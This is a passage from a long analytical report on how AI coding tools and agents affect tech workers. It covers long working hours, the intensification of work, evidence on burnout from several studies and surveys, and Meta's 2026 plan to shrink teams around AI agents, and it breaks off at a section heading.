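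Orosz thought the hours were unlikely to fall while AI remained so popular. A company gains little advantage from a 72-hour week once its rivals adopt it too, but its staff still lose their weekends.

### What long hours do to health

In 2021 the World Health Organization and the International Labour Organization estimated that working 55 or more hours a week caused 745,000 deaths from stroke and heart disease in 2016. People who worked those hours had about a 35% higher risk of stroke and a 17% higher risk of dying from heart disease than people who worked 35 to 40 hours. The estimate combined pooled results from studies that followed workers over time with surveys of working hours around the world.

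A 996 schedule falls well inside this range, even after subtracting two hours of breaks a day. But most of the deaths were among people aged 60 to 79 who had worked such hours in middle age or later. Many engineers at AI start-ups are in their twenties, when strokes are rare. If their usual risk were 1 in 10,000 a year, a 35% increase would mean about one extra stroke every three years among 10,000 engineers. The risk would be much higher for an older engineer who kept up the schedule for decades.

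The studies also cover many kinds of job, and people who work very long hours may differ from their colleagues in other ways that affect their health. The estimates group together all weeks of 55 hours or more, so they can't show how much worse 90 hours is than 60. They also can't show whether a sprint of a few weeks does lasting harm, but they are a serious reason to avoid permanent 72-hour weeks. Exhaustion can appear much sooner than heart disease, and burnout surveys are a better guide to it.

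### Where extra hours stop adding output

The economist John Pencavel studied the output of British munitions workers, most of them women, during the First World War. In *The Productivity of Working Hours* (2014), he found that output rose in proportion to hours up to about 50 a week and more slowly after that. Those who worked 70 hours a week produced little more than those who worked 56. Working without a day of rest also reduced output.

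If the same were true of programmers, a start-up that moved its staff from 56 hours a week to 72 would gain almost nothing from the extra 16. But munitions workers repeated a physical task, and their output was easy to count. Programming is more varied, and an engineer absorbed in a problem may work well late into the night. Coding agents weaken the comparison further, because they keep producing code even when the person supervising them is tired.

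Other differences make long hours look worse for software. A tired munitions worker mostly made fewer shells, but a tired engineer can approve a fault that takes colleagues a week to find. Michael Leiter, a psychologist quoted by SHRM, an American association for personnel managers, said of 996 that "people cannot maintain quality under such schedules". Checking agents' work also takes concentration, which Willison found he had used up by late morning. Pencavel's 50-hour threshold is therefore not reliable for programmers, but his results give employers good reason to check whether the last 20 hours of a 72-hour week produce anything useful.

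Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, told staff "We generally don't work overtime" in a discussion that Tencent Technology obtained and transcribed. He said this was because research needs a relaxed environment and DeepSeek does very few things. He also said he hoped assigned work would take no more than half of an employee's time. Royle puts the company's value at $60 billion.

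Liang was describing his own company, but his listeners knew what hours they worked. Alibaba, Tencent and JD.com also succeeded, and often partly credited long hours, so DeepSeek's example can't prove that shorter weeks are better. It does weaken the claim that American start-ups must adopt 996 to compete with China, since one of their strongest Chinese rivals doesn't use it.

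## An eight-month study of AI use inside one technology company

Employers imposed the 72-hour weeks and the doubling of output, but work can also expand without such orders. Aruna Ranganathan and Xingqi Maggie Ye, of UC Berkeley's Haas School of Business, studied an American technology company of about 200 people from April to December 2025. The company offered all its staff AI subscriptions but, unlike Shopify, did not require anyone to use them, according to ITPro's *AI isn’t making work easier, it’s intensifying it*.

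*AI Doesn't Reduce Work—It Intensifies It*, published in Harvard Business Review in February 2026, reported the study's early findings. Employees worked faster, took on more kinds of tasks and worked during more hours of the day, often without being asked.

### Two days a week in the office

The study is an ethnography, a method based on observing a group of people over a long period. Isarta's *Does AI Reduce Work… or Increase Pressure?* reports that the observation took two days a week. Ye, a doctoral student, watched how employees structured their days and switched between tasks, sat in on meetings and joined everyday conversations. She also did more than 40 interviews with people in engineering, product, design, research and operations, asking them to describe their work and what they now attempted that they wouldn't have tried before. Ye told Laura Counts, who interviewed her for the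 university, that she and Ranganathan had started without a fixed hypothesis about whether AI reduces work.

By asking people about their evenings, a researcher can learn things that don't appear in software logs, such as the logs of the company that ordered a doubling of output.

The study covers only one company, which the researchers don't name, and it has no comparison group without AI. If the company had a busy year, some of the extra work would have come without AI. The research is still in progress, and its findings so far are descriptions rather than measurements of hours or output.

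### Doing other people's jobs

Employees took on work that had belonged to others. Product managers, who decide what a product should do and usually leave programming to engineers, began writing code, and researchers took on engineering tasks. AI filled the gaps in their knowledge, which many found empowering. Landymore reports in *Researchers Studied What Happens When Workplaces Seriously Embrace AI* that the company also gained, because employees absorbed work that might otherwise have justified hiring someone.

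Some of the burden fell on engineers, who had to review and correct code that colleagues had produced by "vibe coding", or describing a program in ordinary language and letting AI write it. For example, a product manager might spend two hours making a search filter this way, and an engineer might then spend 90 minutes finding out why it fails on names with accents. The product manager has done something new and impressive, but the unplanned repair may have left the engineer with less of their own work finished that week.

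### Prompts at lunch and in the evening

Starting a task used to take some effort, such as finding the right files or facing a blank page. With AI, an employee can start one by typing a sentence. People at the company sent prompts during lunch, in meetings and in the evening when an idea came to mind. Some sent one just before leaving their desks so the AI could work while they were away.

Each prompt takes very little time, but someone then has to read the answer. Some employees told the researchers that their time off no longer refreshed them as much. Rebecca Silverstein, a clinical social worker, told Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *In the workforce, AI is having the opposite effect*, that people who give up their breaks also lose time with their colleagues.

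In Green's call centres, software took away the workers' pauses. At this company, employees filled the pauses themselves.

### Several tasks at once

Employees also kept more tasks going at once. Some engineers wrote code by hand while AI produced an alternative version, and others ran several agents in parallel. People revived long-postponed tasks because AI could handle them in the background. Having what they described as a "partner" gave them a sense of momentum.

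The AI partner's work needed checking, however. If an engineer runs four agents and each takes 12 minutes to finish a step, one of them needs attention every three minutes on average. Each time, the engineer has to remember what that agent was doing and judge whether it did the work properly. Employees said they felt they were "always juggling".

Willison (2026), who has no manager to set his pace, recognised the pattern in his own work. He also knew people who were losing sleep because they couldn't resist "just one more prompt".

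Ye was most surprised by how differently people spoke about single moments and about the job as a whole. They felt more capable while prompting and experimenting, but when they looked back on their work overall, some said they were busier, more stretched and less able to switch off. This could make surveys misleading, because an employee might honestly praise the tool in one answer and complain about the workload in another.

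### How a faster pace becomes the normal one

Ranganathan and Ye describe a loop in which AI speeds up some tasks, so people expect work to be done sooner. To keep up, workers rely on AI more, which lets them attempt a wider range of tasks. They then have more work to fit into each day, and the pressure for speed grows again.

Suppose each member of a team finishes four pieces of work a week. AI lets each of them finish five in the same hours with no extra effort. Each then finishes a sixth by sending prompts at lunch and checking the results after dinner. Their manager sees that everyone now finishes six and plans the next quarter on that basis.

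An engineer who starts taking lunch breaks again will finish five pieces of work. That is one more than before the team had AI, but it now looks like the worst performance on the team. The manager has not asked anyone to skip lunch and may not know that they do. The plan is based on the amount of finished work, which doesn't show that people did the sixth piece during lunch.

Employees feel this pressure before any manager acts on it. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez, they felt implicit pressure when they saw one another do more with AI.

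The factory workers Baldamus wrote about usually avoided this trap by limiting their output. People at the technology company took on more work instead, probably because the extra tasks were interesting and the strain took months to build up. Salaried engineers also rarely agree on what a fair week's work is, so they had no shared limit to defend.

Ye warned that constant switching and too little rest can impair judgement and increase errors. An employer that has built the higher output into its plans may therefore lose some of the gain later, through worse work or people leaving.

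### What the researchers recommend

Ranganathan and Ye propose that companies develop an "AI practice", a set of habits that limits when and how people use the tools. One habit is a short pause before a major decision, in which someone has to raise a counterargument or explain how the choice serves the company's goals. Teams could also deal with non-urgent AI results in batches, leaving stretches of the day free of interruptions, and companies could protect time for colleagues to talk.

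These habits are sensible, though the researchers have not yet tested them. Batching results would help the engineer with four agents, who could check all four once an hour instead of being interrupted every three minutes. But none of the habits changes the target of six pieces of work a week. If the target stays, an engineer who pauses more during the day may have to make up the time in the evening. The habits would work better if managers also lowered the target to what people can finish in normal hours.

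### What larger studies find about hours and pay

If AI had the same effect everywhere, working hours should be rising in larger samples too. The evidence conflicts.

ActivTrak, which sells software that monitors employees' computer use, analysed 9,140 knowledge workers and found that those who used AI had workdays up to 90 minutes longer, according to Tech Times' *AI Was Supposed to Make Work Easier* (2026). The figure is for the span of the day, so one prompt after dinner can add hours to it without adding much work. Busy people may also be more likely to use AI.

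The American time diaries that Jiang and colleagues analysed give a better picture of the whole day, because respondents account for all 24 hours in 15-minute blocks. After ChatGPT's release, AI exposure was linked to 3.75 more hours of work and 3.85 fewer hours of leisure a week. Over the full 20 years, people in exposed occupations mainly cut the time they spent relaxing, socialising and travelling, while their screen time hardly changed. The increase in work after ChatGPT's release occurred only in occupations where people weren't already working 45 hours or more a week.

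Danish records show a very different result. In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) surveyed 25,000 people in 11 occupations highly exposed to AI, including software developers, and linked their answers to official records of pay and hours. Two years after ChatGPT's release, people who used chatbots had seen no change in earnings or recorded hours compared with similar people who didn't. The estimates rule out an average effect larger than 2%, or about 45 minutes in Denmark's 37-hour full-time week. Even people who used chatbots daily, or who said they saved more than an hour a day, earned no more as a result.

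Chatbot users did earn 4% to 9% more than non-users, but the records show that this gap already existed before ChatGPT.

| | Ranganathan and Ye | Jiang and colleagues | Humlum and Vestergaard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who | One US technology company of about 200 people | 124,385 Americans outside the technology industry | 25,000 Danes in 11 exposed occupations |
| When | April to December 2025 | 2004 to 2023 | Up to December 2024 |
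| Comparison | None | More exposed and less exposed occupations | Chatbot users and non-users in the same occupation |
| Source for hours | Observation and interviews | Diary of one day per person | Official records |
| Result | Work spread into breaks and evenings | 3.75 more hours a week after ChatGPT | No effect above 2% |

### Why the results differ

The dates matter most for software engineers. The Danish data end in December 2024, when most people were using chatbots that answered one question at a time. Ye began her observations four months later, and by then some engineers were running several agents at once, which was probably rare in Denmark in 2024.

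Employees in a 200-person technology company may also be unusually keen to experiment. The Danish survey included teachers and office clerks, who have less freedom to take over a colleague's job. The estimated effect on software developers' earnings in the Danish study was also close to zero, but Humlum and Vestergaard warn that their figures for single occupations are imprecise.

The two larger studies also measure hours differently. The Danish records probably capture little of the work that salaried employees do at home in the evening. The American diaries would include it if it filled most of a 15-minute block and the person thought of it as work.

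Comparing AI users with non-users would also miss any increase in hours that affected both groups equally, which could happen if AI raised the expected pace for everyone in an occupation. Humlum and Vestergaard checked for this and found that their 11 occupations' share of all hours worked in Denmark had stayed at about 20%. So by the end of 2024, the loop that Ranganathan and Ye describe had not noticeably lengthened recorded hours in those jobs.

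The American increase in working hours seems too large for AI tools alone to explain. In late 2024, only 28% of workers used chatbots daily, even in Danish workplaces that encouraged chatbot use and provided the tools and training. Adoption is similar in the two countries. If 28% of people in an exposed American occupation used chatbots daily, and only they worked longer, each would have had to add more than 13 hours a week to raise the average by 3.75 hours. The diaries are still good evidence that people in exposed jobs worked more.

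The Danish survey's findings on how people use the time they save are similar to those of the technology company study. About 85% of chatbot users spent the saved time on other tasks, and fewer than 10% took more breaks or leisure. Some also had entirely new tasks, and about a third of the new AI-related tasks involved checking AI's output or making sure people used it properly. Even among people who had never used a chatbot, 4% said AI had given them more work. The figure for teachers was 10%, mostly because they had to watch for students' use of AI, much as the engineers corrected their colleagues' code.

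Danish workers were therefore doing more, or at least different, things in about the same recorded hours for the same pay. It is unclear whether they were more tired, since AI did part of the work. An employee who saves an hour on one report and uses it to write another has produced more without necessarily making more effort, but an employee who writes the second report over lunch has made more effort.

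### Yegge's question about the saved hours

Steve Yegge published his essay *The AI Vampire* in the same month as the Harvard Business Review article. The title refers to a television character who feeds on other people's energy. Yegge believes AI can make a fluent developer about ten times as productive, so he does not object to the technology.

Yegge asks who captures the value. In the scenario that Willison quotes, the employer keeps all of it. At the other extreme, the developer would do what used to be a day's work in 48 minutes and take the rest of the day off. Yegge concludes that the answer "must lie somewhere in the middle".

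A developer who worked four hours a day at that rate would produce as much in a day as they used to in five. The employer would get five times the output for the same salary, and the developer would have every afternoon free. Even if productivity had really only doubled, four hours would produce as much as a full day used to. But developers can't take the afternoons off individually, because any colleague who stays until six will look twice as productive.

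The Danish results are closer to Yegge's first case than to the middle, though the gains were much smaller than tenfold. Few workers took the saved time as leisure, and 97.7% of chatbot users said AI had not affected their earnings. Humlum and Vestergaard don't show that employers profited from the saved time, because some of it may have gone into better work for customers. Jiang and colleagues do find a benefit to American companies. Where AI exposure predicted one more hour of work a week per employee, the company's yearly return on assets was about 0.26 percentage points higher, compared with an average return of 5.4%.

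Yegge blames companies, but his own difficulty stopping complicates his argument. LeadDev, a publication for engineering managers, reports that he calls programming with AI "genuinely addictive" and falls asleep suddenly after long sessions. In LeadDev's 2026 survey, 45% of respondents said they were working more hours than a year earlier, up from 38% in 2025. Among the most senior engineers, the share rose from 28% to 53%. These engineers usually have the most control over their time, though they may also have the most code to review.

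### How much of the pressure comes from managers

The company did not require staff to use AI, but their work still grew. One employee told the researchers, "you don't work less. You just work the same amount or even more." This weakens the view that employers cause the pressure through mandates and targets. A company that drops its AI mandate, as Meta did, should not expect its engineers to work less as a result.

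An employer could argue that nothing needs fixing, because product managers chose to write code and enjoyed it, and a rule against sending prompts after 6 p.m. would treat adults like children. Many engineers would resent such a rule, and some do their best thinking at night.

Employees can reply that none of them chose the pace that resulted from their individual decisions to send prompts. Those decisions also gave the company extra work without hiring. Whether or not AI is compulsory, staff who expect a performance review know that someone will compare them with their colleagues.

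Other evidence suggests that managers account for part of the pressure. Jiang and colleagues found that after the pandemic moved many jobs out of the office in 2020, employees whose work AI could monitor more closely worked about 2.2 more hours a week, while self-employed people in similar occupations did not work longer. Where companies had to compete hard to keep skilled staff, the increase in hours linked to AI was 2.9 hours a week smaller, a difference about as large as the average increase of 2.8 hours.

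In Denmark, 8% of chatbot users had entirely new tasks where their employers did nothing to promote the tools, compared with about 17% where employers promoted them. Employers may be more likely to promote chatbots in jobs that are already changing, but the figures suggest that employees create some of the new work on their own and that employers add to it.

American workers describe a similar mixture. In an October 2026 poll for Hubstaff, which sells time-tracking software, 46% of AI users said they were expected to handle more after they started using AI, and 26% said they put the time they saved into extra work, according to EconoTimes' *Computer-Based U.S. Workers Report Higher Work Demands After AI Use* (2026). The poll doesn't show who expected more of them, and some workers may belong to both groups.

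Managers can cause the pressure without giving an order, by treating their team's output last quarter as the minimum for the next. They are also best placed to relieve it, because they can reduce the whole team's normal week from six pieces of work to five, while an engineer who stops working at lunch falls behind colleagues who carry on.

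## Surveys of burnout among software workers, 2025 and 2026

The employees Ye observed felt busier and less able to switch off, but she did not measure burnout, which is lasting exhaustion, detachment and a sense of ineffectiveness caused by work. Several surveys from 2025 and 2026 asked people in the technology industry about burnout, or about stress more broadly. Thousands answered, and many said they were worn out, but the surveys are much weaker evidence on whether AI is the reason.

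### Demands, support and control

In *From Gains to Strains*, Feng, Afroz and Sarma (2026) studied software developers using the job demands-resources model, which psychologists developed in 2001 to explain burnout in any occupation. Job demands are the parts of work that take sustained effort, such as a heavy workload. Job resources are the parts that help people cope, such as training or control over how they do the work. The model predicts burnout when demands exceed resources.

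Suppose two engineers must both deliver features twice as fast with a coding agent. One chooses which tasks to give the agent and has had a week to learn it. The other must use it for every task and has had no training. The model predicts more strain for the second engineer, although both have the same target.

The researchers emailed developers in 56 open-source communities, including projects run by Microsoft, Google and Netflix, and offered entry into a raffle for a $50 gift card. They received 688 responses and kept 442. Nine in ten of these developers were men, and six in ten had worked in the industry for more than ten years.

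Developers mostly rated their agreement with short statements on a five-point scale. The statements covered pressure (for example, whether performance evaluations depended on using AI well), workload, control over one's work, the employer's help in learning AI, and burnout. One statement was about whether the developer felt positive about using AI.

Feng and colleagues analysed the answers with partial least squares structural equation modelling. This method combines the answers on each subject into one score, giving more weight to the statements that best represent that subject. It then estimates how strongly each score is associated with burnout when the other scores are held constant. To check how much the results could vary by chance, they repeated the calculation on 5,000 random resamples of their respondents.

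| Score | What it combines | Link with burnout | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job demands | Pressure to use AI, and workload | +0.40 | 0.31 to 0.48 |
| Job resources | Control over work, and help in learning AI | −0.36 | −0.45 to −0.28 |
| Favourable view of AI | One statement | −0.25 | −0.33 to −0.15 |

The links are measured in standard deviations, which show how far people typically are from the average. An otherwise typical developer whose demands are one standard deviation above average would be expected to score 0.40 standard deviations above average on burnout. If the scores follow a bell curve, about 65 in 100 developers would score lower than that. Together, the three scores account for about 40% of the variation in burnout between developers.

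Workload contributed more to the demands score than pressure to use AI did, and the separate contribution of pressure narrowly missed statistical significance. At least two of the four workload statements, including "My job requires me to work harder", are about work in general, and the model leaves out how often each developer used AI. The best-supported finding is therefore that overloaded developers are more burned out, which would have been true before AI. Some of that link may come from the wording, because one burnout statement is about whether the workload is manageable, although statistical checks indicated that the two scores measure different things.

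The developers' written comments are better evidence that AI adds to their workload. One said that AI helped, but not enough to make up for the extra work they were expected to do because of it. Another wrote that "the tools are fine" but that their effect on leadership's expectations was "absolutely awful".

### Which resources helped

Developers with more control over their work and more help in learning AI were less burned out, and control mattered more. Some who described a calm experience said their employer left the use of AI up to them and had not changed what they had to deliver.

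Feng and colleagues call these resources a buffer, which strictly means that they make a heavy workload less harmful. But they test a simpler claim, that people with more control and training are less burned out at any given level of demands. By their estimates, a developer would need resources about 1.1 standard deviations above average to offset demands one standard deviation above average.

Burnout did not differ reliably by role, experience or company size, but factors that contribute to it did. The researchers sorted employers into four size groups, from under 50 staff to 5,000 or more. With each step up in size, developers reported 0.41 points more pressure to use AI on the five-point scale, 0.28 points more help in learning it and 0.13 points less control over their work. Pressure was therefore about 1.2 points higher at the largest companies than at the smallest. People who mainly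 write code also felt more pressure than people in other roles.

Of 361 written answers about training, 22% reported no meaningful support from the employer and 15% described self-teaching. An AI mandate increases the demands on workers and reduces their control over their work. An employer that leaves staff to learn on their own, as Shopify largely did, worsens both problems.

### How developers experience the strain

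Technostress is the strain of using and adapting to technology, and researchers usually divide it into five types. Participants in *Technostress in the Age of AI*, a study of 121 software professionals in 26 countries, described four of them.

| Type of technostress | Meaning | What participants described |
|---|---|---|
| Overload | Technology makes people work more or faster | Checking and correcting generated code |
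| Complexity | People feel their skills are inadequate | Code that looks right but is hard to understand |
| Uncertainty | Tools and practices keep changing | Something new to learn every week |
| Insecurity | People fear losing their jobs | Fewer openings, especially for juniors |
| Invasion | Technology intrudes on private life | Not a theme in the answers |

Developers seem to feel the demands of AI mainly when checking its output. When the researchers asked about difficult experiences with AI, 59 participants described extra or more intense work and 63 described software that was harder to understand, control or maintain. Only 10 mentioned workplace changes, such as new expectations or taking over the job of a laid-off colleague. Participants mentioned managers more often in answers about technical work, where 28 described faster work that brought higher expectations or left less time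 to learn.

One participant said that developers are still responsible for what AI-written code does but have "way less control over it". In the job demands-resources model, this means that a demand (responsibility) has stayed the same while a resource (control) has shrunk. Another participant found reviewing and debugging AI-written code more mentally exhausting than writing code from scratch.

The absence of invasion is surprising, given how work spread into lunch breaks and evenings at the company Ye studied. People may not see a prompt they chose to send at 9 p.m. as an intrusion. Participants also came from many kinds of employer, and most joined through Prolific, a research recruitment website.

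The counts don't show how common these problems are, because participants were asked for bad experiences. Even so, 13 said they had none to report or that AI had made their work easier. When asked about their careers, 29 saw AI as an opportunity or had no concerns.

### Two surveys of newsletter readers

Lenny Rachitsky and Noam Segal have twice surveyed readers of Rachitsky's newsletter for people who develop technology products. Segal and Rachitsky (2025) reported in *How tech workers really feel about work right now* that 44.7% of more than 8,200 respondents were moderately, very or completely burned out, which they call significant burnout. A year later, Segal and Rachitsky (2026) reported in *How tech workers are feeling in 2026* that the share was 55.7%, including 26.2% who were very or completely burned out.

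Chance could produce a gap of about two points in samples of this size, far less than the 11-point increase. But the 2025 figure covers all respondents, while the 2026 figure covers only the 5,332 of 5,920 who were in work. If a tenth of the 2025 respondents were also out of work, and none of them was burned out, the rate among people in work that year would have been 49.6%. Even on that extreme assumption, burnout would have risen by six points.

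The mix of respondents may also have changed. In 2025, full-time employees reported nearly twice as much burnout as self-employed people and contractors. If the rates were 50% and 25%, a change in the mix could explain the whole increase only if the share of full-time employees had grown by 44 points, which is implausible. Burnout probably did rise among these readers, though the exact size of the increase is uncertain.

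How far the rise applies to programmers is less clear. In *How tech workers are feeling in 2026*, 46.9% of respondents were product managers and only 12.6%, about 670 people, were engineers. In 2025, engineers and founders reported much less burnout than other groups. Cawley (2026) reports in *New study shows concerning rise in developer burnout* that a separate study by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, also found burnout rising among developers.

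In the 2026 survey, 82% of respondents said AI made them at least moderately better at their jobs. They mostly described "better" as producing more, faster, and many doubted the quality of the output. These are self-assessments, and METR's experiments showed that developers can badly misjudge their own speed.

Segal and Rachitsky also asked what worried people about AI's effect on their careers. Respondents chose having to do more for the same pay (51%), an unsustainable pace (46%) and a decline in the quality of their work (41%) more often than losing their job to AI (22%). One respondent doubted that anyone could do only creative or strategic work for eight hours a day, and added, "I used to take rest during repetitive tasks."

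ZDNET's *The top AI fear for 6,000 tech pros isn't losing their jobs* (2026) quotes an AI application architect at the delivery company UPS who had noticed colleagues arriving early, holding meetings over lunch and leaving later. He was doing the same, "just to get ahead of the curve".

### The half who feel stronger

Segal and Rachitsky asked how working with AI had changed how respondents saw themselves as professionals. The largest group, 49%, felt "amplified", meaning able to do more and better work. They were the most optimistic about their careers and the least burned out. Many respondents said AI had made their work exciting again, and one senior product manager compared it to being in an amusement park.

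Some workers have good reason to see AI as more than a burden. Tools that take over tedious work and let one person attempt a project that used to need a whole team count as a resource in the job demands-resources model. Feng and colleagues found that developers who felt positive about AI were less burned out than others with the same job demands and resources. Fortune (2025) reported research in which four in ten white-collar workers credited AI with less stress and a better work-life balance. An employer who withdrew the tools to protect staff from burnout would make many of them unhappier.

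Only 18.9% of respondents felt less sure of their place or less valuable, although Segal and Rachitsky describe the other half of the workforce as shaken. Another 27.4% said AI was changing their role in a way that was neither clearly good nor clearly bad, and 3.2% saw no change.

People who feel stronger can still be exhausted. Founders were the happiest group in the survey and had the most control over their work, yet 47% were at least moderately burned out. Across the whole sample, 77% chose at least one positive and one negative emotion about AI. The survey also can't show whether AI made the amplified group thrive, because people with good jobs, interesting projects and time to experiment may get more out of it.

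### A survey by labour campaigners

A much smaller survey by TechEquity, a research and advocacy group in Oakland, California, and the worker-led organisation What We Will had bleaker results. It covered 373 employed and unemployed technology workers across the United States. KQED's *AI Is Making Tech Workers ‘Anxious and Overworked,’ New Report Says* reports that 78% said AI had increased stress at work. Among those with jobs, 64% said AI had significantly changed their workplace and 76% were concerned about its effect on job security. One respondent was no longer sure they could write code by hand.

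On the survey form, What We Will said that its founders had set it up in response to mass layoffs, as part of the Tech Workers Coalition, a grassroots labour organisation, and that the answers "could support pro-labor legislative campaigns". Stating this purpose openly was fair to respondents, but engineers who were content had little reason to fill in the form. The 78% is therefore good evidence of what worried workers say about AI, but not of how many workers are worried.

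In TechEquity's survey, 76% were concerned about AI's effect on job security, while 22% in Segal and Rachitsky's survey feared losing their job to AI. Much of the gap may come from the questions, since TechEquity asked about any effect of AI on job security, while Segal and Rachitsky's respondents picked their worries from a list. When Segal and Rachitsky asked directly about being laid off in the next year for any reason, 41.2% were at least moderately worried.

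Other polls have also found heavier workloads. In one by the technology conference Web Summit, 59% of respondents said AI had increased their workload (Constantin, 2026, *AI workload rises for 59% in tech, Web Summit survey finds*). Each new poll of volunteers adds less evidence than it seems to, because the same kinds of people may be answering all of them.

### Other explanations for burnout

AI could be wearing engineers out without giving them more work. In *Engineers grieve a job that no longer exists*, Bilić Arar (2026) reports the argument of Annie Vella, an engineering leader and researcher, that many engineers are losing the part of the job that defined them, because they became engineers to build things and now supervise agents and review code. In Vella's research, 77% of engineers said they spent less time writing code. At one company, several engineers resigned at once, some hoping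 the old job would come back and others leaving the industry. If Vella is right, a lighter workload wouldn't cure this kind of burnout.

*The Psychological Costs of Artificial Intelligence Adoption in Software Engineering* supports part of her argument. It reports interviews with 21 people at a large Danish software company that had promoted AI for a year, with staff "ambassadors" and a scale on which employees assessed their own progress. Few of those interviewed opposed AI, but they described a disrupted sense of craft, less satisfying work and anxiety about being accountable for AI's output. The researchers compare this with coal mining in the 1950s, when mechanisation left miners anxious and took away the roles they had identified with.

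But the interviewees also described more intense work. Bilić Arar writes that engineers' burnout is not about workload, yet cites Feng and colleagues, who found that workload was the larger part of the demands linked to burnout. Their study did not ask about identity. Both explanations can be true, since reviewing an agent's code for six hours can be tiring as well as less enjoyable than writing it. To tell them apart, a survey would need to record both how much people work and how much of that time they spend building things themselves.

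Layoffs are another possible cause of burnout. More than 200,000 technology workers lost their jobs in 2026, by one count that KQED cites. In Segal and Rachitsky's survey, worry about layoffs was more closely tied to career pessimism than anything else they measured, but it had almost no connection with whether AI was taking over parts of a person's job. Layoffs can also increase the workload directly, as they did for the technostress participant who inherited a data scientist's tasks.

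Some executives expect fear to help. Fortune (2026) reports that chief executives link layoffs to AI partly because they hope the remaining staff will adopt it faster. Hans De Witte, an emeritus professor of work psychology at KU Leuven, calls this belief "dangerous" and says decades of evidence show that insecurity lowers performance. One of the four burnout statements in Feng and colleagues' questionnaire is about feeling secure in the job, so a developer who sleeps well but expects to be laid off would score as somewhat burned out.

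The evidence that office attendance rules contribute to burnout is weaker. Cawley (2026), in *Women in tech are reporting higher levels of burnout than ever before*, reports that they were among the causes blamed, along with pressure to be visible and to be productive with AI. Segal and Rachitsky found almost no difference in burnout between remote, hybrid and office workers in 2025, and only small differences in how they felt in 2026. But only a tenth of the 2026 respondents worked entirely in an office, and Segal and Rachitsky did not separate people who liked going in from people who had been ordered back, so they could have missed stress caused by the order to return rather than by office work.

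The best predictor of burnout in their 2026 data was the quality of a person's manager, ahead of role, company size and feelings about AI. In 2025, people with excellent managers reported 31% less burnout than people with ineffective ones. Burnout may itself explain part of this difference, since exhausted people probably judge their managers more harshly. Managers also set targets and decide how much control people have over their work, so pressure to produce more with AI may reach engineers through bad managers.

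Poor management explains who is burned out better than it explains why burnout rose. Between the two surveys, the share of respondents who rated their manager highly effective barely changed, from 26.6% to 25.5%, and the share who rated theirs ineffective fell from 42.3% to 36.5%. AI and layoffs fit the timing better. But Segal and Rachitsky first asked about layoff worries, and first asked most of their AI questions, in 2026, so they can't show whether either changed as burnout rose.

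### What these surveys cannot prove

A larger sample doesn't remove the bias that can arise when people choose whether to answer a survey. Suppose 20,000 of 100,000 technology workers are burned out. If 6% of the burned-out workers answer a survey about how people feel at work, and 2% of the others do, the survey gets 1,200 burned-out respondents and 1,600 others. It would report a burnout rate of 43% when the true rate is 20%. A survey could also underestimate burnout if the most exhausted people ignore it. Comparing two years helps only if the same kinds of people answer both times.

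A survey that asks people only once also can't show which way the cause runs. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that developers who were already burned out, perhaps because of a deadline, might use AI differently. Someone having a bad week may also give gloomy answers about workload, managers, AI and burnout, which would link the answers even if none of these things caused the others. Feng and colleagues write in their abstract that AI adoption "heightens burnout", but in discussing the paper's limits they describe the results as associations that should be a starting point for further work.

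Surveys would be much better if they followed the same people over time. Researchers could draw a random sample from company payrolls, ask about burnout before people start using agents, and ask again every few months. *At What Cost?* notes that only a few studies of AI-assisted programming measure burnout or stress, and recommends established questionnaires for both, along with measures of mental effort such as how often developers switch between tasks. Records of sick leave and resignations would add evidence that doesn't depend on respondents' mood on the day of a survey.

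Even then, the people who took up AI early would differ from those who waited. A company could deal with this by introducing its AI mandate in stages, with half its teams, chosen by lottery, starting in January and the rest in July. It would measure burnout in both groups in December, March and June. Layoffs, office rules and a bad year for the industry would affect both groups about equally, so a gap that opened between them by June would probably be due to the mandate.

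A company would need about 400 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference in burnout of 0.2 standard deviations, half the size of the link between demands and burnout. It would need more if teammates tend to feel alike. The company that ordered its 802 developers to double their output was barely large enough for such a test. Adding a burnout questionnaire to experiments like the autocomplete trials at three companies would cost little.

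Most large technology companies probably can't test a first mandate this way any more, because nearly everyone there already uses AI, but they could still test a remedy. A company could randomly choose half its teams, let them decide when to use agents, and give them paid time to learn, while the other teams carried on as before. If Feng and colleagues are right that control and training protect developers, burnout should fall in the chosen teams within a few months.

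## Meta's 2026 plan to replace staff with AI agents

Many technology workers told survey researchers that they feared layoffs, but few could know what their employers intended. Employees of Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, learned details of their company's plans in August 2026, when the news agency Reuters published Katie Paul's *Mark Zuckerberg had a bold plan to replace Meta staff with AI* (2026). The article drew on internal documents and recordings and on interviews with more than 20 people who knew the company. It described a plan for AI agents to take over much of the daily work of thousands of employees. Meta laid off about 8,000 people on 20 May 2026. The night before, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had called off planning for another round in November.

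### From small teams to Project OT

Meta's executives spent 2025 studying how AI start-ups organise their staff. Alex Schultz, the chief data officer, and Naomi Gleit, the head of product, visited Asia and admired start-ups that had arranged their staff around AI, according to The Next Web's *Meta planned to cut some teams by 60%*. Gleit said many of the ideas Meta tried came from its own teams.

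Ime Archibong, a vice-president at Meta, tested five "pods", each with two or three engineers and a designer. The pods had to build prototypes in four-week sprints, while other teams followed six-month plans. Arise News' *Meta's AI Workforce Revolution Falters As Zuckerberg Scraps Second Layoff Wave* reports that Archibong told colleagues AI tools let them "explore more ideas with less cost and higher fidelity". By October 2025, Meta was using an internal guide called the AI-Native Playbook to encourage other teams to copy the pods. A product team of 10 to 20 specialists would become a pod of three to five people. Engineers, designers and product managers would all have the title "builder", and layers of middle management would disappear.

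In January 2026 Zuckerberg and his senior executives met at his compound in Hawaii and planned Project OT, short for Organization Transformation. Small, "talent-dense" groups of employees would supervise AI agents, and executives explored scenarios that shrank many teams by as much as 60%. The cuts would come in May and November. Meta would also close vacancies and push out people it considered poor performers.

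One human resources executive expected the cuts to match or exceed those of 2022 and 2023, when Meta cut about 25% of its staff. Fortune (2026) reported that Meta had about 79,000 employees at the end of 2025, so a 25% cut would have affected nearly 20,000 people.

Meta confirmed the project, the two rounds and the 60% figure, but said the figure applied only to scenarios for certain teams and that it never meant to cut 60% of the company. Politis' *Inside Meta's Failed Plan to Replace Staff with AI* reports that several major units were outside the exercise and that the scenarios always included moving people to other work instead of dismissing them. Although companies do model extreme cases that they never carry out, Meta was already introducing the small teams. By June at least 11 units had adopted pods, and replacing a team of ten with a pod of four is a 60% cut.

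### How much more each person would have to produce

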